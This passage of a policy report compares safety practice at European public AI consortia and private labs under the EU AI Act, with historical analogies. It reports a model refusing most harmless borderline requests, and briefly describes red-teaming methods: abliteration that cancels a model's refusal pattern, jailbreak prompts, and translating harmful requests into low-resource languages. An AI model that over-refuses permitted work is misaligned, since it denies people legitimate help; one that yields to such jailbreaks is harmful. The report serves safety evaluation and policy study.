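A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. The standard rises as the most advanced models improve, and the largest training runs of 2026 may have used hundreds of times 10^25 FLOP, so Domyn would have a reasonable case for EUROPA. The developer has to supply the evidence, its safeguards don't count in its favour, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Domyn would also find the argument awkward to make, because the Commission has advertised EUROPA as "designed to perform at the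 forefront of global AI capabilities".

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

The Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models only in general terms. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into specific commitments in its chapter on safety and security. A signatory writes a safety framework that states which risks it will accept. It must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and sends the AI Office a report when it releases the model. If someone steals the weights, the signatory must make a first report within five days.

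Signatories also have to assign responsibility for systemic risks within their organisation. A company can do this with an organisation chart, but a consortium has to agree which partner's employee can make decisions that bind the other partners. Agreeing on this would be useful even for projects below the threshold.

Signatories can skip the chapter's security measures for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption would probably cover EUROPA. It is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it is less helpful before training, when the partners must choose security measures without knowing how capable the model will be.

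The code is voluntary. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed at the start and that Meta had announced it would not. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Domyn. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The list includes Aleph Alpha, whose research arm belongs to OpenEuroLLM, but not Charles University.

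Domyn's signature leaves unclear whether it will apply the safety chapter to EUROPA. The chapter is meant for developers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that other developers may sign it voluntarily and should then specify which models they will apply it to. The public list gives no such details for Domyn. Domyn will have to meet the Act's safety duties regardless of its signature if EUROPA crosses the threshold. If EUROPA stays below it, outsiders would learn much more from a public statement that Domyn will follow the chapter anyway than from its name on the list.

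Companies have practical reasons to sign the code. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow it, and may count adherence in their favour when setting a fine. A developer that hasn't signed must show compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the code, and can expect more requests for information. For a university with a small legal department, following a ready-made code may well be easier than designing an alternative.

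### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a risk or recall the model, and impose fines. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

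A recall doesn't remove copies of published weights, so to prevent harm from an open model the AI Office would have to act before release. Developers who expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute have to notify it early, perhaps before training starts, so it has time to ask questions. A consortium that expects to stay below that threshold doesn't have to tell the AI Office its plans.

In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission encouraged informal cooperation during training. It also promised particular consideration for developers that had never released a systemic-risk model, so that they could bring one to market on time. The promise covered models already trained or planned in August 2025, so EUROPA may be too late to benefit. It still shows that the Commission weighs timely release alongside safety when dealing with newcomers, as every public consortium would be.

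The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a law known as the digital omnibus. The amendments mainly delay the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or medical devices. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, they did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU, so the code will remain voluntary.

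The omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over products that a company builds on its own model. If Domyn offered a chatbot based on EUROPA, the AI Office could enter its premises, copy records and question staff. It could make Domyn's promises legally binding and impose a penalty for each day Domyn failed to comply. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

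They would not apply to a consortium that only publishes weights. They also apply only when the same company, or group of companies, supplies both the model and the product. Supervision can therefore be divided when partners split the work. If a Fraunhofer institute built a chatbot on a model that Domyn had released, national authorities would normally supervise the chatbot, while the AI Office supervised the model.

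Lawmakers added a requirement that the AI Office have adequate resources, but made it subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee more staff.

### When the Commission funds and regulates the same model

The Commission and EuroHPC JU launched the contest that EUROPA won (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC JU's machines will train the model, and the Commission has half the votes on its board. The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for enforcing the Act's rules on such models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented the guidelines on those rules in July 2025 (EUbusiness, *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*). In June 2026 she welcomed EUROPA as proof that Europe "can match the best".

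Officials may still act on a dangerous result, but the risk of leniency is greater when the law gives them discretion, such as over whether to accept that a model has no systemic risk, or whether to open an investigation shortly before a planned launch. A delay would embarrass the institution that chose the project. The Commission could also find it harder to be strict with private labs, because a company facing a fine would ask whether EUROPA had received the same treatment.

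The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. From the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety. After years of criticism that the two roles conflicted, Congress split the agency in 1974 and gave safety to a separate regulator. The EU's Galileo satellite programme avoids part of the problem by giving the European Commission a seat but no vote on the board that approves launches.

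One defence of the current arrangement is that funding gives the Commission more control than regulation alone. A regulator has few powers over an ordinary research project before release, whereas a funder can write conditions into the contract, ask for test results during training and stop supplying computing time. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge contest already requires open weights and full alignment with the AI Act, according to *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, an announcement by Cineca, the Italian computing centre that runs Leonardo.

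This is an advantage, and a private lab's investors rarely use their money in the same way. But the contest's conditions could conflict. If tests showed that the weights were too dangerous to publish, withholding them would break the promise of openness, so the contract needs to say that safety comes first. And if officials cut off the computing time, their own project would fail.

An outside evaluator would reduce the conflict without a new law, because the Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. An independent scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to risks. The Act makes the European Data Protection Supervisor responsible for overseeing AI systems that EU institutions use themselves, but it has no such arrangement for models that the Commission only funds.

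The conflict is probably manageable for EUROPA, since its model is unlikely to be more dangerous than others already available. It would be more serious for EFAI, which the Commission helped to start and which may have enough compute to cross the threshold several times over. The Commission could name the outside evaluators before EFAI's first large training run, when neither side knows what the evaluators will find.

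### If the consortium has immunity

The AI Act covers providers that place models on the EU market wherever they are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It exempts international organisations only in narrow cases of police and judicial cooperation. A consortium set up by treaty would therefore probably have the same duties as a company if it published a model in the EU. But it could have immunity from legal process, as CERN does, and the AI Office might then be unable to collect a fine from it or enforce a recall.

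The extent of the immunity would depend on the treaty and on whether the EU itself had agreed to it. Companies that built products on the model would still have to follow EU law, but they couldn't fix a failure in how the consortium had trained or tested it. The founders could avoid the uncertainty by accepting the AI Act in their treaty, much as ITER's members accepted French safety law. EFAI is less likely to face this question because its founders have chosen to make it an ordinary body under EU law.

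## Safety practice in public consortia and private labs

Most public models are below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, so the law doesn't require their developers to test them for dangerous abilities. Developers largely choose what to test, and their choices vary widely. The Swiss team behind Apertus gave a government weapons laboratory early access to its latest model, while the developers of EuroLLM reported no safety test at all. The leading companies do more than either, but outside experts give the best of them only a C+.

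### The tests on Apertus 1.5

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss developers trained both of their models further and taught them to handle images and sound. For the larger model, this took another 2 trillion tokens, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing its total training compute to roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Anyone can retrain an open model to stop refusing harmful requests, so the team also wanted to know what its models could do without refusals. It made an "abliterated" copy of each release candidate by finding the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal and cancelling that pattern. It ran the tests that assumed a malicious user on both the copy and the original.

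The automated tests included HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The testers gave the model these requests both directly and inside jailbreaks, which are prompts that people have written to trick models into answering. The smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion weights, complied with 1.3% of the direct requests and 31.5% of those in jailbreaks. The team also used WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, on which guessing would score 25%.

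| Model | Developer | Harmful requests it complied with (HarmBench) | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | Swiss public institutions | 26.5% | 53.5% |
| Apertus 1.5, 70B | Swiss public institutions | 29.1% | 56.7% |
| OLMo 3, 7B | Ai2, an American non-profit | 21.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | Alibaba | 1.6% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Meta | 39.2% | 57.1% |

HarmBench mostly measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while WMDP roughly measures the hazardous knowledge it would still have if it stopped refusing. The larger Apertus model has about as much of this knowledge as Llama 3.3, which has been available since December 2024, so releasing Apertus probably gave people who would misuse it little they didn't already have.

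Both models resist harmful requests better than their predecessors did, but they also refuse far too many harmless ones. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% early in post-training to 81.5% at the end. Some of these requests are reasonable to refuse, so the exact figure means little. Still, because the model refuses so many borderline requests while nearly a third of jailbreaks succeed, it seems to react to alarming words more than to what the user wants.

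The larger model did not go through the last training stage, which taught the smaller one to follow the project's published charter of values. Xu and colleagues describe that stage as the one aimed most directly at safety. The larger model still scored higher than the smaller one on following the charter, so leaving out the stage may not have done much harm.

The manual tests could block a release. Testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They included Serbian because it has less training data and a different alphabet. They held long conversations with the normal models, pretending to have a harmless interest in weapons and other dangerous subjects.

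For weapons, the team assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home, which ruled out biological and nuclear weapons because they need specialised equipment or materials. The abliterated copies wrote realistic-looking recipes, but none was complete enough to follow or added anything to what is already on the web. The models refused less often in Serbian, which was also the only one of the five languages in which they did not reliably warn against dangerous health advice.

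Three outside organisations had early access to the models. Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, received them for tests related to such weapons. The defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus received them for an overall risk assessment. The security firm Orange Cyberdefense found them of limited use for hacking and well behind other common open-weight models. The project's safety lead then made a recommendation, to be considered with the full results when deciding on release.

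This is a good procedure for a model of this size, and other public projects could afford to copy much of it. Some of the evidence is weak, though. The team reasonably keeps its test criteria private because they could help people misuse the model, but this means the published report contains mainly conclusions. In one test, the team was somewhat reassured that free online detectors could recognise the model's propaganda as machine-written, although few people run a detector on a social media post. It also accepted the weaknesses in Serbian partly because other open-weight models did worse, which is a low standard because a developer can nearly always find a less carefully built model for comparison.

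A month before the release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations also tried out the weights to check that their software was compatible. If the safety tests were still running then, a decision not to release would have come too late to keep the weights private.

### EuroLLM, OpenEuroLLM and BLOOM

EuroLLM's developers come from universities and companies in several countries, so the project is closer to a public consortium than Apertus is. *EuroLLM-22B* reports results on ten English and eight multilingual benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, instruction following and translation, but not safety. The model card for a smaller version, utter-project's *EuroLLM 9B 2512*, warns that it may produce harmful content because the developers have not aligned it to human preferences.

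Xu and colleagues tested EuroVLM, a related model that can read images. It complied with 52% of harmful requests that came with pictures, compared with 38% for the smaller Apertus model and 18% for one of Google's open-weight Gemma models.

OpenEuroLLM released its base model Prelude on 3 December with most of its training data, its training logs and the data summary that the AI Act requires (Cornelißen, 2026, *Prelude 9B*). The consortium trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens, using roughly 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. In *Prelude 9B*, OpenEuroLLM cautions that the model is "not instruction-tuned or safety-aligned yet". A version for dialogue should follow within weeks.

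The release does little harm, because stronger base models are already available. But OpenEuroLLM's published plan did not make the release depend on a safety test. Its list of 11 deliverables includes no safety framework or test for dangerous abilities, and the final evaluation report is meant to cover "multilingual and regulatory aspects". The project's first-year report also mentions no safety work.

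BigScience tested BLOOM mainly for bias, using pairs of sentences in English and French, one more stereotyped than the other. BLOOM favored the stereotyped sentence about half the time, as an unbiased model would, though the test covered only two languages and a few kinds of prejudice. BigScience did not test whether BLOOM could help with weapons or hacking. Few developers ran such tests in 2022, and the model was probably too weak to help much.

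### What public projects mean by "trustworthy"

European projects often promise trustworthy AI. One of them, the EU-funded consortium TrustLLM, trained a 7.8-billion-parameter model for Germanic languages. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the project's results, which include methods for factual correctness, a dataset for measuring bias against minorities and tools for filtering training data. A later CORDIS summary adds bias datasets for Danish and Dutch and the lawful collection of web pages.

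OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes the planned models as open, compliant and diverse, and mentions AI safety alongside alignment with the AI Act. The first Apertus report, by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, also emphasised data compliance, language coverage and transparency.

In practice, "trustworthy" mostly means lawful, well documented, accurate and fair. Schools and courts need all of this from a model, but a model that meets these standards could still help someone break into a hospital's computers. Apertus 1.5 is the main exception because its developers also tested for severe misuse, though they did not include a manual test for loss of human control. That gap is small for a model they did not design to act as an agent, but it would be serious for EFAI, which plans to do research on agents.

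### What the leading companies do

Anthropic first applied the stricter safeguards in its safety framework in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model crossed the framework's threshold for help with weapons, though it had not shown that the model did. It added filters for questions about weapons and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, so that staff would have more time to notice a theft.

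Companies publish their test results in system cards when they release new models. Like the Apertus team, the leading labs test versions of their models that don't refuse requests. They go further by testing whether a model can do AI research on its own and whether it deceives its developers.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by early June:

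| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, so its high standards are unsurprising. The experts relied mainly on public information, so a company that does good work in secret would score badly. But they specifically complained that no company had run trials with human volunteers to measure how much its current flagship model would help someone trying to misuse it. Almost none had an independent review of its safety tests, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that many of its employees were using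 the model before outsiders finished testing it.

The experts were also unsure who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Most consortia have the same weakness, although the obstacle would be the partners rather than a chief executive.

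Governments test some company models too. In December 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1, which they ran before its full release. The model solved 45% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tested.

Governments can also step in after a release. Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and in June 2026 the company publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds. The Swiss developers of Apertus couldn't obey such an order because the model's weights are already public.

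Mistral, the best-known European developer, came last in the index. It had published no safety framework and did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office but not to publish them in full. It may therefore have a framework that outsiders haven't seen.

### Commitments that companies have changed

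Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened earlier pledges to pause if a model became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic used to promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were not ready. Under the third version of its framework, it will only consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

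OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed, and then announce the adjustment.

This argument has some merit, since a pause may achieve nothing if a more reckless company takes the place of the one that stops. But every company can make the same argument about its competitors, and outsiders have no good way to tell when it is merely convenient. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this voluntary system is eroding before governments have established a durable replacement.

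Some companies have strengthened their safety commitments. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misaligned behaviour and internal use of models to its framework. Meta now describes risks in more detail and rewards outsiders who find catastrophic ones. These changes came as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, which suggests companies were at least partly preparing for regulation.

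Between 2024 and 2026, all four companies gradually dropped their earlier bans on military use. But companies do sometimes give up revenue for a principle. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

### The practices side by side

| Practice | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Apertus 1.5 | OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM |
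|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, though many thresholds are hard to measure | Private criteria for the release decision | None published |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Weapons, hacking, AI research and deception | Some weapons, hacking and sexual abuse | None reported |
| Outside safety tests before release | Yes, but limited independence | Two government bodies and a security firm | None reported |
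| Adversarial tests in many languages | Methods still developing | Five languages, by hand | None reported |
| Incident reporting | Some public reports on misuse of their own services | Updates to registered users, but no view of how they use the model | No view of how people use the model |
| Data documentation | Little detail | Every dataset, with its licence | Most datasets and the training code |
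| Weight security | Published standards, few verifiable details | Open after release; outside testers had earlier access | Open weights |
| Safety staff | Dedicated teams | A safety lead and team | None mentioned in their reports |

The public developers are clearly ahead on data documentation. Researchers can inspect Apertus's training data, but not the data used to train Claude or GPT models. Weight security is the hardest area to judge because companies reveal few details for fear of helping attackers. The institute's experts did not try to grade it.

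Testing in many languages could become a strength of multinational consortia. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and GPT-4 complied with 79% of them, compared with fewer than 1% in English. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that the same answer may also be harmless in one country and dangerous in another.

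European developers can now use *RefusEU*, a dataset from the Polish research institute NASK. Each training example combines a dangerous question with a good refusal and a bad answer that NASK obtained from a model that does not refuse. The questions cover 14 categories of crime and 10 styles of attack. Testing every combination once takes 140 questions per language, or 5,040 for the 36 languages in Prelude.

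A computer can ask 5,040 questions in an afternoon, but checking whether the translations make sense and whether the answers are really harmful takes longer and requires fluent speakers. A consortium with 20 partners already employs many of the speakers a company would have to hire, although they would need some training in security.

### Ownership, capability and money

People who favour public development often argue that investors and competitors push companies to cut corners. The Future of Life Institute warns that competition may reward profits over safety, and publishes its grades partly to counteract this. The weakened pause pledges are good evidence that competition affects companies, since some of the new conditions mention rivals.

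They are weaker evidence about ownership. Governments compete too, and EFAI's founders started it largely because they fear depending on the United States and China. A government that believes it is in a race might be no more willing to pause than a company. None of the European consortia has published a pause pledge, so we can't compare how well they would keep one.

Others argue that companies are the safer developers because they have the strongest models and the largest safety teams. The three companies at the top of the index are also among the leaders in capability. But money evidently doesn't guarantee good safety work, even if it makes it possible. xAI has far more computing power than the Swiss team, and the experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

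The HarmBench results are also evidence against a simple effect of ownership. Of the models in that comparison, Alibaba's complied with the fewest harmful requests and Meta's with the most, and both are companies. The Swiss and non-profit models were in between. Alibaba still received a D- in the index, which is possible because a model can do well at refusing harmful requests even if its developer publishes almost nothing about how it manages risk.

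Public consortia face less pressure to sell than private labs do. The Swiss developers of Apertus 1.5 released it even though a commercial chatbot that refused as many requests would lose customers. They may have been willing to put caution before popularity, or the core team of only 23 people may have run out of time to reduce the refusals, which they list among the model's limitations.

Public developers have deadlines and reputations to protect instead. OpenEuroLLM's first models were due on 31 July 2026. Prelude came out four months late, before its safety training. Releasing it at that stage could reflect pressure to publish something, but the delay suggests that the deadline was not very strict, and developers of open models often release a base model first.

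Other fields offer better evidence that public ownership doesn't guarantee safety. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned power plants and water utilities in the United States broke environmental and drinking-water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to face penalties. NASA, also a public body, launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold. The official inquiry found that pressure to keep to the schedule had contributed to the disaster. Some of that pressure was commercial, because NASA also sold satellite launches. AI has far fewer settled safety rules than drinking water, so the comparison is loose, but it counts against assuming that a public developer will be more careful.

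A fair test of whether ownership affects safety practice would need a public developer with a frontier model, and none exists. The leading labs test for more dangers than the developers of Apertus do, partly because the labs' models can do more. The developers of Prelude would have little reason to spend months checking whether it could escape human control.

Capability and budget only partly explain the differences in safety practice. EuroLLM and Apertus are both public projects with models of broadly similar ability, yet only Apertus's developers reported safety tests. Mistral has more money and stronger models than either, but has published no safety framework. Apertus may differ because it had a safety lead responsible for recommending whether to release the model. But it is only one case, and as a national project it could turn to its own government's laboratories. A multinational consortium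 would first have to agree on which country's laboratory to use and which partners could see the results.

EFAI could afford such a role and a supporting team. Twenty people at €200,000 each would cost €4 million a year, or 2.5% of the private money it expects annually. Recruiting them would probably be harder, because most people who have tested frontier models work for the companies or for government institutes.

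## How a public developer can change what private labs do

A good safety team at EFAI would make EFAI's models safer, but companies would still build nearly all of the most capable ones. The team would do more good if companies copied its methods. Supporters of public AI often hope for this. Public bodies in genetics and spaceflight have tried to influence other developers, with mixed results. A new developer could also make things worse by pushing companies to hurry.

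### How practices spread

A company could pick up a safety practice from a public developer in at least six ways:

| Channel | How it could work for AI | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods and tests | A company uses a test or data filter that a consortium released | The method is cheap and still works on stronger models |
| Public procurement | A public body makes safety tests a condition of a contract or of free computing time | The company needs the business, and one safe product costs it less than two versions |
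| Technical standards | A consortium's procedure becomes part of an international standard | Laws or large customers require the standard |
| Staff who move on | Engineers take their habits to a new employer | The project taught them safety work, and the new employer gives them time for it |
| Better-informed regulators | Officials learn from a consortium what is feasible | Officials can check the advice, and the consortium's models are comparable with the companies' |
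| Competition | Users switch to a public model, or companies change to keep them | The public model is nearly as good |

EuroHPC could use the procurement channel now, because it gives start-ups computing time and could ask for safety tests in return. This would influence a small company that can't otherwise afford the computing time, but not OpenAI.

Staff have already moved from public projects to companies. Several of BLOOM's developers, including Teven Le Scao, first author of its paper, later joined Mistral. They knew how to train a large model, but they had no routine to bring with them for testing whether a model could help with weapons or hacking, because BigScience had not tested BLOOM for this.

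### The Bermuda rule and Celera

In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of human DNA. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the meeting's best-known result to research on a worm. John Sulston and Robert Waterston had been sequencing the worm's DNA and sharing their data long before publication, so that laboratories could check one another's work and avoid duplicating it. They proposed that the Human Genome Project release its sequences every day. Some delegates worried about errors, and one said, "I don't want to see sloppy stuff out there."

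The project adopted the rule, which also made it harder for anyone to patent the genes. Germany, France and Japan had conflicting policies and had to make exceptions to stay in the project. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, could insist on the rule because they paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Laboratories that broke it could also expect the breach to count against their next grant application. The Bermuda rule also spread within the project because scientists found it useful.

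The funders had no such power over Celera, the company Craig Venter started in 1998 to sequence the human genome within three years. Celera planned to release data every three months. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* quotes Venter's reply to the project's complaints: "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never".

Celera published an incomplete draft of the genome in 2001. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but nobody could pass it on, and companies needed a licence to sell anything based on it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. The public project kept sequencing, and by 2003 it had released every gene in Celera's draft.

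In 2005 Celera stopped selling subscriptions and gave its data on humans, rats and mice to a public database. Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, said in The Scientist's *Dueling Databases* that it would be surprising if any company now planned to rely on such a database for its income.

Celera never adopted the daily rule, but it changed its business after the public project gave away an equivalent product. This competitive pressure depended on the public scientists being as good at sequencing as Celera was. EUROPA is unlikely to put the same pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI, although a free model that writes excellent Slovenian could take customers from a company that sells a mediocre one.

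### What Celera's restrictions cost

The economist Heidi Williams used this episode to measure how much restrictions on existing knowledge slow later research. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010), a working paper published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2013, followed 27,882 genes. Celera's restrictions had covered 1,682 of them for up to two years.

The simplest comparison is between Celera's genes and other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories used 3% of Celera's genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4% of the others.

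This comparison could be misleading because public laboratories had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, which may have left Celera with less interesting ones. When Williams adjusted for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, the estimated loss fell to between 20% and 30%.

Williams also followed individual genes over time. Once a gene entered the public domain, scientists published about 0.11 more papers on it a year, an increase equal to 45% of the average for all genes. A gene's lasting features, such as its medical importance, can't explain this increase.

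The last test used only Celera's own genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict its release year, so the comparison is close to a randomized experiment. The genes released in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers a year as the others, but scientists still knew less about them at the end of the decade. The extra year of restrictions seems to have put research on these genes about a year behind, and it did not catch up.

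The three methods have different weaknesses, and all of them suggest that the restrictions slowed research, so together they are good evidence that this happened. They don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera, because, as Williams says, its arrival may have led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner. She suggests that paying the company a lump sum to release its data might have kept that gain without slowing later research.

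The study strongly supports an AI consortium publishing tests, tools and harmless data promptly, but it is a weaker argument against delaying a model's release for safety tests. Celera's restrictions lasted much longer than the two months suggested earlier for OpenEuroLLM, and Williams had no reason to measure misuse, since someone with bad intentions can do little harm with a gene sequence for a diagnostic test.

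### ESA's debris rules

A dead satellite can stay in orbit for decades, and a collision can turn it into thousands of fragments that threaten other satellites. Since 2002, the main space agencies have had a guideline that satellites in low orbits should come down within 25 years of the end of their mission. In November 2023, ESA cut the limit to five years for its own missions and required a better than 90% chance that disposal would succeed. According to ESA's *New Space Debris Mitigation Policy and Requirements in effect*, the rules apply to everything ESA newly procures, so a company that wants to build a satellite for ESA has to design it to meet them.

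ESA also hoped to influence international standards. Its staff planned to draft the agency's own standard in six months, since they could control its content and pace, and then try to add its requirements to international standards over the following years. This order makes sense because an international committee can more easily adopt a rule that somebody has already tried.

For everyone else, ESA helped more than 40 organisations draw up the Zero Debris Charter, a two-page text with targets for 2030. SpaceNews reported that the charter is not binding. ESA's *Twelve countries sign the Zero Debris Charter* (2024) announced the first national signatures that May. By November 2025 the charter had over 200 signatories, including 21 governments.

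Germany, Britain and Spain are on ESA's list of signatories, but France, Italy and the United States are not. France and Italy are two of ESA's three largest contributors. Amazon's satellite internet project and Airbus have signed, but SpaceX, which operates by far the most satellites, has not. Several law firms have also signed, though they have no satellites to dispose of.

In its annual review of space debris, ESA (2026) found that the share of rocket stages that operators steered back into the atmosphere rose from 10% to more than 65% over the past decade, and that more satellites now leave orbit on time. But ESA warned that compliance is still too low to keep orbits usable in the long run. It also noted that its five-year limit binds only its own projects.

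ESA also attributed some of the improvement to large constellations of communication satellites. Many of these satellites fly so low that air resistance brings them down within a few years, and almost 90% of constellation satellites meet the 25-year limit without a special manoeuvre. Their owners mostly chose low orbits for commercial reasons, such as faster connections.

The American regulator also moved before ESA did, adopting a five-year limit in September 2022. Advanced Television's *ESA* notes that this limit covers networks licensed in the United States, which include SpaceX's. ESA therefore can't take much credit for the change so far. Its procurement rule may still have an effect, but it is too early to judge because a satellite ordered in 2024 could easily work until the late 2030s.

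A charter would probably be easier for an AI consortium to launch than a binding rule, but much less useful. Hundreds of universities and small companies could sign it without anything changing at the few companies that train frontier models. Conditions on the consortium's own contracts and computing time would reach fewer organisations, but those organisations would have to comply.

### EMBO and the recombinant DNA rules

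In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some feared that they might create a new disease, and in July 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. An international conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions in February 1975, and the NIH then began to write detailed guidelines.

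The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading biologists, ran fellowships and courses with government money but had no power to regulate anyone. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how a small EMBO advisory committee still influenced the rules on both sides of the Atlantic.

Many committee members also sat on the bodies that advised their own governments, and several smaller countries were waiting for EMBO's opinion before deciding anything. In April 1976, Dutch officials asked the committee to assess a particular experiment. EMBO also helped sponsor a course in London on handling dangerous microbes. Six European scientists took it, including committee member Charles Weissmann, who later became chair.

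At its first meeting in February 1976, the committee proposed that Western Europe adopt the forthcoming American guidelines, which it called "the upper limit of stringency necessary". Weissmann wrote to the NIH a few days later that the evidence did not justify tightening them further. The science journalist Nicholas Wade described EMBO's influence as a kind of veto power, because American scientists did not want stricter rules than their European competitors had.

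The committee then helped loosen the guidelines. In late 1977 it recommended much lighter precautions. It approved an experiment with virus DNA in a French laboratory under moderate protection, although American rules required the highest level for such work. That December its secretary, John Tooze, told an NIH hearing that the American rules were too strict. American and European virologists met at Ascot in England the next month and concluded that growing virus DNA in bacteria was no riskier than working with the virus itself. The NIH adopted most of their recommendations in December 1978.

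EMBO did not achieve this alone. Many of the Americans already wanted the change, and European advice gave them a respectable reason to make it. Tooze recalled, in an account published by EMBO, that the Americans came to Ascot looking for a way of "dismantling where they'd got themselves".

EMBO's most useful contribution was probably an experiment in which its scientists put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria, and tested whether the combination could infect mouse cells. None of the combinations was as infectious as the virus DNA alone, and most were much less so. But the team published this in 1979, after the NIH had relaxed the guidelines. Other evidence supported the change by then, and decades of routine laboratory work have since given little reason to think it was a mistake.

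The committee's members still had a personal interest in the outcome. Tooze said openly that many of them wanted to do these experiments, and they worried that stricter European rules would put them at a disadvantage. The committee also opposed new laws on recombinant DNA in West Germany and Denmark. It may have been right about the risks, but regulators who relied on the committee were taking advice from the people they would regulate.

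An AI consortium would be in a similar position. Its engineers could show the AI Office how to test a model and which rules achieve nothing, which officials have few other ways to learn. But they would also want to finish and release their own models, and could warn that Europe will fall behind. Officials should give more weight to published experiments than to opinions, and should also ask evaluators who have no model of their own to release.

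### How an extra developer can speed up a race

Competition can change a public developer too. The Human Genome Project planned to finish by 2005 and to publish only near-perfect sequences. After Celera announced its plans, the project moved its deadline to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first. The draft's lower quality did little harm in this case because the scientists could correct the errors later.

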